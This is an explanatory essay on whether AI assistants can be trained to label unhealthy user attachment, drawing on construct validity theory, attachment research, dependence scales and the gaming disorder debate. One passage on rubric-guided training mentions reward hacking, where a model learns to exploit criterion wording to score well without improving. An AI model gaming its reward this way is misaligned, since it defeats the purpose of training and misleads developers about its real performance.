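# Can AI Assistants Be Trained to Recognise Unhealthy Attachment? Construct Validity, Diagnostic Criteria and Training Labels

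## What assistants are trained to detect, and what it means for a label to be valid

Some companies that make AI assistants train them to recognise users whose emotional attachment to the assistant looks unhealthy, and to respond to those users differently, for example by encouraging them to spend time with other people. This training depends on labels, which are the categories that a person or a model assigns to a message, a conversation or a user. Both OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and documents from Anthropic contain labels for attachment. Whether such a label identifies a real and harmful condition is a question about measurement. Psychologists have argued over such questions since the 1950s, because most of what they test for, including anxiety and intelligence, also can't be observed directly.

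Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "I look forward to talking to you every evening." The user has reported a habit and some pleasure in anticipating it. A labeller who marks this as a sign of unhealthy attachment also claims that the user is attached to the assistant and that the attachment is, or soon will be, bad for them. If the label also affects the reply, using it implies that this user is better off with a different answer from the one other people would get. Much of this depends on the user's sleep, friends and work, which the labeller cannot see.

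Existing questionnaires interpret the same sign in opposite ways. In *Internet Addiction*, Young (1999) adapted the criteria for pathological gambling into eight yes-or-no questions about internet use, the first of which counts anticipating the next online session as a form of preoccupation. Young classed patients who answered yes to five questions as "addicted", but added that the questionnaire's construct validity still needed study. But media researchers have long used a scale for the ordinary ties that viewers form with people on screen, which includes an item about looking forward to watching the character in the next episode. When Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026), in *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*, gave this scale to two samples of 500 US adults, the average score was slightly above the midpoint, even though they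 had asked some respondents to think of a character they disliked. We therefore cannot tell from a user's statement alone whether looking forward to something is a symptom or an ordinary feeling.

### How a label enters training

Developers first write a taxonomy, a guide that defines the categories and describes wanted and unwanted replies for each. People or models then sort example conversations into these categories. A grader, usually another language model, scores the assistant's replies against the guide. Developers then train the assistant further to make high-scoring replies more likely, and test it on conversations they left out of training.

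Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described one such pipeline at OpenAI in detail. It dealt with requests involving crime, hate speech, erotic content and self-harm, and had nothing to do with attachment, but the machinery carries over. One policy sorted requests into categories. A second policy assigned each category a type of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state, or compliance. The researchers broke these policies down into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". They labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's estimated probability that each statement was true then became one of the numbers φ in the reward:

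total reward = general helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The weights w set how much each number counts. The largest grader model agreed with the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest agreed 43.8% of the time.

If the taxonomy lists the message about evenings as a sign of unhealthy attachment, the same training process applies. The grader gives more points to a reply that brings up the user's friends than to one that is merely warm, and after enough rounds the assistant brings up friends whenever it gets a message of that sort. None of these steps requires anyone to find out whether people who write such messages are in any trouble. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already deliberated and agreed on the policies, and they put policy design outside the scope of their work. That is reasonable in a paper about training methods, and it caused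 few problems because most of their statements concern things a reader can check in the reply, such as whether it contains an apology. A reader can't check for harmful attachment in the same way. A grader that agreed with human labellers about it 93.6% of the time would have learned the labellers' opinion, which may or may not be correct.

Training on written criteria has since become common. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) review dozens of methods, many of which add up weighted scores for separate criteria, much as Mu and colleagues did. They consider the wording of the criteria a weak point. Judges' scores can shift with the phrasing, and a model can learn to score well by exploiting the wording without getting better at what the criterion was meant to assess, which is known as reward hacking.

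*Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example of how developers test the result of training. The experiment used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. At the best checkpoint, the model met every criterion on 30 of 81 held-out prompts, up from 21 before training. When a second model judged freshly generated replies, the result also suggested improvement but was inconclusive. A clear result would have been good evidence that the model had learned to meet the criteria, but the experiment did not test whether the criteria themselves were valid.

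### Reliability and validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from observable signs called indicators. Unhealthy attachment is a construct, and the sentence about evenings is a possible indicator of it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measure of the construct it names. Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

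Reliability is a more modest property than validity, requiring only that a repeated measurement give the same result when the thing measured has not changed. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021), who brought this body of theory to machine learning, retell the case of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, explains that random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. A developer who averages a grader's scores over ten runs therefore removes much of the random error but none of the systematic error.

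A measure can be consistent and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care. Some hospital programmes offer extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, and the software that selects them often uses the cost of their care to stand in for need. Costs are easy to record, and the same records give the same total every time. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had received less costly care than white patients with comparable needs, a problem that rerunning the software would not have exposed. In one system that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

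An attachment label could fail in the same way. If a rule flagged every message in which a user looks forward to the next conversation, two labellers would apply it almost identically, but their agreement would not be evidence that the flagged users were worse off than anyone else. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, meaning that the items of a test rise and fall together, may lower validity. A checklist with five versions of "I would miss you" would have high internal consistency but include nothing about harm.

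### What counts as evidence of validity

Labels can be checked against an expert's judgement, but Cronbach and Meehl were wary of treating any such judgement as the correct answer. They imagined a psychologist who tests for "compulsive rigidity" by watching whether patients count the dots in a drawing, and who validates the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient counts no dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is therefore another indicator of rigidity, possibly no better than the dot counting. Clinicians who label chat transcripts are in a similar position, with less evidence than they would have if they met the patient in person.

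Cronbach and Meehl proposed spelling out a theory of the construct, a network of claims about what it does and does not go with, and then testing those claims. Their illustration is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it also correlates with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make ambition an unlikely explanation, and the correlations near zero are as important to that conclusion as the high ones.

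Later writers have sorted this evidence into kinds. Content evidence concerns whether the indicators cover the construct. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, describe a study in which teachers rated more than 1,300 items from an adult reading test and found that about a quarter did not measure their objective well enough. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two faults in content, and most measures have both. A measure may leave out part of the construct, as an attachment label would if it counted affectionate phrases but ignored lost sleep or neglected friends. It may also pick up something irrelevant, such as an effusive writing style. Interviews can uncover this second fault. Sireci and Benítez report that Spanish respondents to a question about family were thinking of their extended family, while Dutch respondents usually meant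 their household, so identical answers were not comparable. Users may differ at least as much in what they mean when they tell an assistant they love it.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and it is only as good as those measures. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests as if they were new crimes. It would probably agree well with other scores built on arrests, because they share this fault. Agreement between two attachment labels is similarly weak evidence of validity if both descend from the same addiction questionnaire.

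Discriminant evidence shows that a measure is distinct from measures of different things. An attachment label should be distinct from measures of things such as heavy use, loneliness, depression and plain friendliness. Some correlation with these is expected, since a lonely person may well be more likely to become dependent, but too strong a correlation is a problem. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an item on a children's intelligence test would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age. Similarly, a label that correlates almost perfectly with hours of use is probably a measure of hours of use.

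Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from a check that engineers routinely run, which is whether a classifier reproduces human labels on conversations it has not seen. Predictive validity requires a link between the measure and something outside it that the construct ought to be related to. For attachment, this might be distress during a service outage or a shrinking circle of friends six months later. A classifier can match its labellers perfectly and predict neither. Evidence of predictive validity matters most here because calling an attachment "unhealthy" means claiming that it is harmful.

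The last kind of evidence, and the most disputed, concerns the consequences of using the measure. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) treated whether a test is adequate as a scientific question and whether its use is appropriate as an ethical one. By 1995 Messick was arguing that consequences belong within construct validity, though not as a separate type, because the values at stake are already part of what a score means. Even a construct's name can carry a value judgement, as "unhealthy" does. He did not think every bad consequence counts against a measure. If a label hurts people because it mistakes warmth for dependence, the measurement is at fault, but if an accurate label leads to harm, the problem is policy. Jacobs and Wallach go further and list consequential validity as a separate component. Sireci and Benítez acknowledge critics who think validity should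 concern only whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. That view is tidier, but a training label exists to change what an assistant does, so it makes little sense to validate it without considering the consequences of acting on it.

### Three uses of one label

US professional standards for testing define validity in terms of a test's proposed use, and Shepard (2016) stresses that validity research must therefore address specific purposes. Sireci and Benítez conclude that a test may be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Attachment labels have at least three uses.

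One use of these labels is to estimate how common unhealthy attachment is. The estimate can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags forty users and misses forty others, the total is still correct. The developer needs to measure both error rates well on a representative sample of conversations, and needs evidence that the definition matches the condition named in the published estimate.

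A label can also help to grade replies, as in the training pipeline. The important evidence for this use is whether people who receive the preferred reply fare better than people who receive another. How accurate the label needs to be depends on the preferred reply. A friendly question about how the user's evenings have been will do little harm to someone wrongly labelled. A suggestion that they are relying on the assistant too much might embarrass them or put them off mentioning it again, so a developer who wants to train that reply needs much better evidence about who will receive it.

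Flagging a live conversation is the most demanding use of a label, because the label is then a judgement about one person and errors can't average out as they can across a group. The developer has to know what share of flagged users really have the condition, and how the flag affects those who don't. For decisions about individuals, Cronbach and Meehl hold that anyone using a test before there is enough evidence for it isn't justified in basing a final decision on the result, and may at best treat it as a suggestion that other evidence must confirm. In the middle of a conversation, an assistant has little other evidence apart from what the user says when asked.

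## Attachment, reliance, dependence and addiction are different things

A developer who wants to flag unhealthy attachment must first decide which condition to flag. Researchers who study people's ties to chatbots often use "attachment", "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" for the same behaviour, although each word has a narrower meaning in the field it comes from. Each condition also requires different evidence, because a user can spend long hours with a chatbot without having an attachment bond with it, or be sad to lose it without being addicted.

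### The attachment bond

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) describes his model as a control system, like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether a protective figure is available. If the child is frightened or the figure leaves, the child's sense of that availability drops below a set point, and the child cries, follows or clings until that sense recovers. Later researchers took the set point to be a feeling of security rather than physical nearness, which makes the model easier to apply to adults. Bowlby's triggers also include tiredness, illness, pain and unfamiliar surroundings, and Khan and Blagrove point out that a distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone.

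Psychologists recognise an attachment bond by four functions. The attached person wants to stay close to someone, called an attachment figure, and suffers when they are apart. The person also turns to the figure for comfort when distressed, using them as a safe haven, and draws enough confidence from them to explore and act independently, using them as a secure base. A girl uses her father as a safe haven when she runs to him after falling off a climbing frame, and as a secure base when she climbs higher because he is watching.

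Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, distinguished attachments from other affectional bonds. By her criteria, as Khan and Blagrove describe them, an affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally, and ties a person to a particular figure whom no one else can replace. The person wants contact with that figure and feels distress at involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment if and only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the figure and uses the figure as a base from which to explore. Even a strong friendship can therefore meet the five conditions for an affectional bond without being an attachment. Distress at separation is part of every affectional bond, including many healthy ones.

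Attachment has to be to one particular figure, so time spent together, though common as evidence, is a poor test of it. In the first study to follow infants as they formed attachments, the figure an infant chose was not reliably the one who did most of the routine care. Likewise, a user who spends six hours a day with one assistant may be content to switch to another. Khan and Blagrove, who write mainly about robots, want researchers to offer people an alternative, much as experimenters let an animal choose between a familiar partner and a stranger.

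### Whether people form attachment bonds with AI

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps display all four functions. The main evidence for closeness is a survey in which users of the companion app Replika rated it closer than anyone in their lives except a close family member. The evidence on separation comes partly from Reddit posts, which became sadder after Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play. When asked how they would react to losing various things, users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but not to be noticeably more disappointed. For the safe haven function, experiments have found that talking to a companion temporarily relieves loneliness.

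De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. That evidence includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers said they practised social interactions with AI companions. These are benefits, but neither shows that users ventured further because the companion made them feel safe. The label "hyper attachment" is also hard to reconcile with the survey on mourning, in which users expected to mourn a pet more than the AI.

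A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* (2026), by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, was more sceptical. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the team examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed and two preprints, and used seven other reviews and essays for context. They separated physical robots from software and checked what each study had measured before accepting its terms. They also distinguished attachment from attributing human thoughts to a machine, sensing that someone is present, and enjoying friendly company. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with an attachment bond, but we would also expect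 it from pleasant company.

Impram and colleagues concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the 12 studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They found a wide spectrum of involvement and no single path from warm feelings to disorder. They disclosed that the detailed records of their original database search did not survive, which is a serious weakness. They later checked every included source against published records, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked. Nobody can now reconstruct which studies they rejected at the first screening, and they describe the set as non-exhaustive. Their conclusion also reflects missing evidence, so it does not rule out attachment or addiction. For example, a study cannot show that participants lacked a secure base if the researchers never asked about one.

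De Freitas and the sceptics accept the same four attachment functions and disagree mostly about how much proof each one needs. De Freitas draws evidence for the functions from different studies of different users. Khan and Blagrove would want a researcher to demonstrate the safe haven and the secure base within the same relationship before calling it attachment. Their standard is better for labelling an individual, because a user who shows one function may not show the others. The case for attachment is weaker still with general-purpose assistants, since De Freitas reports that ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

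### Attachment style and ties to media figures

Attachment style is a trait that a person brings to relationships in general. Psychologists usually describe it with two dimensions. People high in attachment anxiety worry about rejection and seek reassurance, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and keep their distance. Someone can have an anxious style without being attached to any AI.

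Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang's study, covered in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, treated attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI and problematic use as three separate variables. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, partly because they also reported a stronger emotional attachment. Developers can learn something from this about who may be vulnerable, but they can't use attachment anxiety as a measure of emotional attachment or problematic use.

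A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional tie to a media figure, such as the television characters in Möri and colleagues' study. The concept fits chatbots only partly because a chatbot, unlike a television character, responds at once, adapts to the user and may remember earlier conversations. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a purely one-sided model can't capture the experience.

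### Reliance, dependence and addiction

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or help with feelings. People rely on friends, diaries and music in the same way, and it can be common even among people who don't think they do it. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Because the behaviour is so common, it can't be used to identify the few students who may be in trouble.

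Emotional dependence is reliance so strong that the person copes badly or suffers without the AI. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes it from other use by how much a person needs the conversation to manage distress and whether they keep control of their use. People who use an AI about the same amount can casually enjoy it, get some extra reassurance from it, or give it a much more central role in their emotional lives.

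"Suffers without the AI" is the weak part of the definition because it also describes a person who has lost something they loved. The definition therefore has to rely mainly on whether the person can cope. If the service goes down for an evening and will be back in the morning, a dependent user may be unable to calm down, sleep or make a small decision, although they have lost nothing for good. Researchers use a separate term, functional dependence, for needing an assistant to finish one's work.

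Behavioural addiction is a disorder of impaired control over an activity, which the person continues despite serious harm. Attachment is to a figure, so a gambler can be addicted to slot machines without feeling affection for any of them. In Dolan's account of the distinctions behind the Impram review, problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Because any one of these is enough, problematic use is broader than addiction and can include both a person who neglects a hobby for a chatbot and one who loses a job over it.

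### Distress at separation or withdrawal

The definitions conflict most directly over distress when the AI is unavailable. In attachment theory, distress at separation is part of a normal bond. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which applies the theory to endings of human-AI relationships, compares this distress to bereavement. Questionnaires modelled on addiction classify very similar feelings as withdrawal. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that many measures of AI dependence adapt addiction symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and tolerance, and may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Other measures cover strong emotional attachment but contain no indicators of dependence.

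Some researchers combine the two readings. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, includes work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment to a system combined with difficulty stopping. It also describes users who feel "incomplete" without access, and researchers who take this discomfort as evidence of a deeper emotional bond. Under such a definition, a stronger bond brings a person closer to a diagnosis whether or not their life is going badly.

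Ainsworth's condition that attachment is to a particular figure suggests one way to tell the two apart. A smoker in withdrawal will usually feel better after a cigarette of another brand, but meeting another man of her husband's age does not relieve a widow's grief. If a user's distress disappears as soon as they open a rival chatbot, they were probably missing the activity or the help. If they want one particular companion back, with its memories and manner of speaking, they are more likely grieving. This is only a rough guide, because someone could be attached to one companion and also unable to control how much they use it.

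Experimenters can run into the same difficulty when they choose a measure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment whose core measure of attachment was how sad users felt each week when conversations ended. A relationship-seeking AI raised this measure by about 6 percentage points. It also raised reliance and self-disclosure, which the researchers also counted as measures of attachment. This is good evidence that an AI's design affects such feelings. But sadness at the end of a chat covers at most one of Ainsworth's conditions, and people often confide in others who provide no secure base.

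### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have written questionnaires for most of these concepts, but the questionnaires' names can be misleading. The table gives one item from each of four scales that chatbot users answered, either in work by Chen and colleagues or in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026).

| Questionnaire | Sample item | Intended meaning of agreement |
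|---|---|---|
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) | "I would feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me" (after an update) | Separation anxiety, as one part of a bond |
| Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) | "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" | Attachment anxiety towards the AI |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | Problematic use |
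| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | Dependence |

EHARS applies the two dimensions of attachment style to a person's relationship with an AI. Its avoidance items include "I prefer to keep distance from the AI". A user who scores low on both dimensions could have a comfortable, secure attachment or hardly any relationship at all. The scale describes how someone relates to the AI, so a developer can't use it alone to tell whether a bond exists.

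Chen and colleagues built HAABI from users' own accounts. They interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI, 35 of whom described the relationship as romantic, and sorted 477 passages from the transcripts into themes. From these they wrote 51 statements, then removed two after a review by three experts. They then surveyed 673 users and chose the final items using data from the 474 who thought of the AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative. They used half of this group to find which items went together and the other half to test the resulting structure. The final inventory has 20 items in four groups: emotional realism (a sense that the relationship is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

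The results support HAABI as a measure of bonding. Its internal consistency was high (0.905 out of a maximum of 1). Scores averaged 2.23 out of 5 among people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant and 4.17 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative, though the same respondents described these relationships themselves. Scores also correlated more closely with the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27), which is evidence that the inventory measures something other than heavy use.

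HAABI has flaws that matter to anyone who wants to use it. The researchers removed every reverse-scored item (one where agreement indicates a weaker bond) because these items formed a separate group. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will therefore get a high score. One of the separation items is about being angry or upset when the AI fails to understand, which has little to do with separation. The paper also describes EHARS and a wellbeing questionnaire as using five-point scales, yet gives average scores of 5.37 and 5.83. This looks like a reporting error that need not affect the correlations, but it makes the averages hard to interpret.

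Chen and colleagues did not aim to determine whether bonding is healthy, and their results would not support treating a high score as a symptom. The average separation anxiety score among the 474 bonded users was 4.02 out of 5, so the typical bonded user would have the symptom. Users with more separation anxiety also tended to score higher on the wellbeing questionnaire (a correlation of 0.32), although it asked how they felt after interacting with the AI, not how their lives were going. The study still used some of the vocabulary of addiction. Its category for distress when the AI was unavailable includes the phrase "withdrawal-like reactions", though the finished inventory calls similar feelings separation anxiety.

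### What young adults mean by dependence

Milton and colleagues compared existing scales with people's own judgement. They asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week what dependence on AI meant and whether it applied to them. The dependent group was the 74 who somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent. Participants also answered items from several published scales.

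People who called themselves dependent and those who did not both disagreed, on average, with the dependence items. The median answer to the statement about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without access was 2 on a four-point scale in the dependent group and 1 among everyone else. The typical member of either group chose the strongest disagreement when asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots or would find losing access unbearable. Answers still rose with self-described dependence, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The scales therefore rank people in roughly the right order, but a cut-off in the middle of the scale would miss most of those who called themselves dependent.

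The written answers help explain the gap. Participants described using AI constantly and for everything, to save effort, and handing over tasks such as learning and making decisions. Several thought their abilities were deteriorating. One programmer now spent more time reviewing code than writing it and had noticed a decline in skill. Only five people in the dependent group reported using chatbots for companionship, although some others relied on them emotionally. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot before they could calm down from a strong emotion such as anxiety, which comes close to emotional dependence.

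Milton and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that current measures overlook dependence as people experience it. They may be right, but participants may also have meant the word in its everyday sense, as in depending on a car. The study didn't independently measure how well people functioned, so it can't show which group was worse off. It does show that developers who ask users whether they are dependent will mostly hear about homework, code and decisions, so they should not report the answers as a rate of emotional dependence.

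### Four invented users

Ingrid is fond of her assistant. She has given it a name, tells it about her garden most evenings and looks forward to doing so. When she has had a bad day she rings her sister, and when the service is down she reads. She enjoys the assistant's company and has a habit of talking to it, but she doesn't use it as a safe haven, and nothing suggests that she needs it. On HAABI she would agree that she often shares her daily life with the AI, and might say that she feels warm when she thinks of it, but neither answer would be evidence of a problem.

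Marek writes software with an assistant for eight hours a day. An outage upsets him because he has a deadline, and he would switch to a competitor if it wrote better code. He has no affectional bond with the assistant, since any sufficiently capable system will do. He may well be functionally dependent on it, and he might worry about losing his skills, as the programmer in Milton and colleagues' study did. A measure of attachment based on hours of use would wrongly put him far above Ingrid.

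Joyce talked to the same companion for two years, including during her divorce, and applied for a new job with its encouragement. Then an update changed its personality. She cried for several days and wrote to the company asking for the old version back, but she still went to work and let her friends look after her. Joyce comes closest to having had an attachment bond, because the companion comforted her and seems also to have given her the confidence to try something new. Her grief is what attachment theory predicts after a loss. Calling her emotionally dependent would require more evidence, for instance that months later she still couldn't get through an ordinary night without the companion.

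Owen role-plays with dozens of characters until four in the morning. He has deleted the app three times and always reinstalled it within a day. He has failed two courses and knows the role-play is the reason. He doesn't much care which character he talks to, and he forgets most of them. Owen has no attachment bond with any of them, but his impaired control and the damage to his education fit the definition of behavioural addiction better than anything in the other three cases. A clinician would still need to know how long this has lasted and whether something else, such as depression, explains it better.

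Joyce would probably score highest of the four on HAABI. Joyce, Marek and Owen would all endorse the item about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without access, each for a different reason. A developer's label based on affectionate language would flag Ingrid and Joyce but miss Owen, who has never told a chatbot that he loves it.

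## The dispute over gaming disorder and problematic internet use

Owen's trouble with role-play resembles a condition that psychiatrists and psychologists have argued about for years. The two main manuals of mental disorders contain no diagnosis of chatbot addiction, but both describe a video gaming disorder, in which people keep playing even though it damages their lives. Both sides in the argument over gaming could draw on dozens of surveys and the experience of specialist clinics, far more evidence than exists on attachment to AI. They accepted that some players are in serious trouble, but disagreed about whether gaming causes it and whether a diagnosis would do more good than harm.

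### How internet addiction entered psychology

The phrase "internet addiction disorder" started as a joke in 1995, when Ivan Goldberg, an American psychiatrist, posted a mock diagnosis online that imitated the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of the American Psychiatric Association. Young's questionnaire, with its gambling criteria, was serious but used much the same method. Both took an existing list of symptoms and replaced the drug or the bet with the internet. Such a list will look like a description of an addiction whether or not there is a disorder behind it, because its writer copied it from one.

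*Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) traces the first reports of harmful over-involvement with video games to the early 1980s, about ten years after commercial games appeared. The American Psychiatric Association gave the idea some official standing in 2013, when the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5, listed "internet gaming disorder" among the conditions that need further study. The same edition reclassified gambling disorder as an addiction, the first that did not involve a substance.

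The World Health Organization (WHO) went further. It consulted 66 experts from 25 countries at yearly meetings that began in 2014, and included "gaming disorder" in a draft of ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its *International Classification of Diseases*. In a letter titled *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017), 26 scholars asked the WHO to remove it. Ten commentaries followed, most in favour of the diagnosis. Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) answered these in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* and asked the WHO to wait for better evidence. Rumpf, Achab and colleagues (2018) replied in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that patients needed the diagnosis urgently. The WHO's governing assembly recognised gaming disorder in May 2019.

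### The two official definitions

DSM-5 describes internet gaming disorder as persistent gaming that leads to significant impairment or distress, with at least five of nine criteria met within 12 months. ICD-11 lists three symptoms and separately requires that the behaviour significantly impair an important part of the person's life, such as family, education or work. A diagnosis requires all three symptoms and the impairment, normally over at least 12 months, though the period can be shorter in severe cases. The table follows the comparison in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025).

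| DSM-5: at least five of these nine | ICD-11: all four of these |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with gaming | No counterpart |
| Withdrawal: irritability, anxiety or sadness without gaming | No counterpart |
| Tolerance: needing longer or more intense play for the same satisfaction | No counterpart |
| Unsuccessful attempts to cut down or stop | Impaired control over gaming |
| Loss of interest in other activities | Growing priority of gaming over other activities |
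| Continuing despite knowing about the problems | Continuing or escalating despite negative consequences |
| Deceiving others about the amount of gaming | No counterpart |
| Playing to escape or relieve bad moods | No counterpart |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Significant impairment in an important area of life |

Nadia, an invented student, plays an online strategy game most evenings and meets five DSM-5 criteria. She plans her next match during lectures (preoccupation), and she is restless and irritable when she spends a week with her grandparents, who have no internet (withdrawal). Easy opponents used to satisfy her, but now she wants harder ones and longer sessions (tolerance). She tells her mother that she stopped at eleven when she stopped at one (deception), and she plays to cheer herself up after a bad day (escape). But she meets none of the four ICD-11 requirements.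 She passes her exams, sees her friends, plays volleyball on Saturdays and goes to bed on time when she has an early train.

A careful clinician could decline to diagnose Nadia under DSM-5 as well, because the definition refers to impairment or distress and her life is in order. But a questionnaire that only adds up her answers would classify her as disordered. In *Inclusion of Gaming Disorder in ICD has more advantages than disadvantages*, Király and Demetrovics (2017) identify her five symptoms as the most disputed, so a player can reach the DSM-5 threshold on disputed criteria alone.

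A rule that requires at least five of nine symptoms allows 256 combinations. Only 31 of them include the counterparts of all four ICD-11 requirements, and 93 leave out the criterion about risking or losing a relationship, job or education. These are possible combinations, not numbers of people, and some of them must be rare. Still, two people with the same diagnosis could share only one symptom, for example if one had the first five in the table and the other had the last five.

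ICD-11 is stricter than DSM-5 in some respects, but it requires fewer criteria. A player with only its four features would qualify for gaming disorder under ICD-11 but fall one criterion short under DSM-5. In *Laxer Clinical Criteria for Gaming Disorder May Hinder Future Efforts*, Pontes, Schivinski and colleagues (2019) argue that requiring fewer criteria could lead to overdiagnosis, although Pontes had earlier signed the paper by Rumpf and colleagues in favour of the diagnosis. Musetti and colleagues describe a comparison by other researchers, who consider the ICD-11 threshold higher because it requires impairment. The second view is more convincing for a case like Nadia's, but it depends on clinicians taking the impairment requirement seriously.

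### Whether the research was good enough

Aarseth and colleagues considered the research too weak to support any diagnosis. Clinical studies were scarce and small, and some survey respondents gave extreme or mischievous answers, which inflated estimates of how many players had a problem. Van Rooij and colleagues added that researchers had drawn at least 19 publications from one dataset on Singaporean schoolchildren without properly acknowledging the overlap, so a reader could mistake one study for many. Van Rooij and colleagues also knew of only three publications on the disorder, out of dozens, that openly shared data and materials.

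Király and Demetrovics, who supported the diagnosis, agreed that the field had too many surveys and too few clinical and long-term studies. But they thought the few clinical and interview studies were enough to establish that a minority of gamers suffer significant impairment related to their gaming. In *Gaming disorder*, Saunders, Hao and colleagues (2017) described young patients from their own practice who played for ten or more hours a day and suffered from sleep deprivation, malnutrition, pressure sores and depression.

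Rumpf and colleagues explained the disagreement partly by profession. Many critics worked in fields such as media psychology and game research, while most supporters came from psychiatry, addiction treatment and public health. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* described a similar split within the American Psychological Association, where members of the addiction division welcomed the diagnosis and a statement from the media psychology division opposed it.

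Clinical experience is good evidence that severe cases exist but poor evidence about where ordinary enthusiasm ends, because healthy players have no reason to visit a clinic. Someone who has never treated a patient can still notice that 19 papers share one sample. Rumpf and colleagues also warned that the gaming industry could use the critics' arguments, although Aarseth and colleagues had stated that they received no industry funding. Supporters also had commitments, since most signatories of the paper by Rumpf and colleagues sat on a WHO advisory group on gaming disorder, and two were WHO staff.

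### Criteria taken from drugs and gambling

Aarseth and colleagues also objected that the criteria were based too heavily on those for substance use and gambling disorders. Regular players often think about games, play to improve their mood or lie to their parents about how long they have played. Criteria based on these behaviours have low specificity, meaning that they flag many people who do not have the condition.

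Király and Demetrovics answered this well as far as ICD-11 is concerned. The WHO had already left out preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, and kept criteria that had at least moderate support among experts. Király and Demetrovics also defended the comparison with addiction in general, pointing out that the theory of addiction covers heroin, cocaine and LSD even though their effects are very different.

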